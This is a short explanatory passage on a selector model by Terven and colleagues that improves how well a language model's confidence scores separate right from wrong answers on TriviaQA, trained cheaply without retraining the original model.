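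Code can correct confidence scores that are consistently too high, but if a model gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence, no threshold can separate them. Terven and colleagues' selector improved the separation without changing the original model. On TriviaQA, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 85 percent of the time, up from 78 percent. Training the selector three times took under two hours in total on a single machine, so many developers who could never retrain the model itself could train a selector like this.
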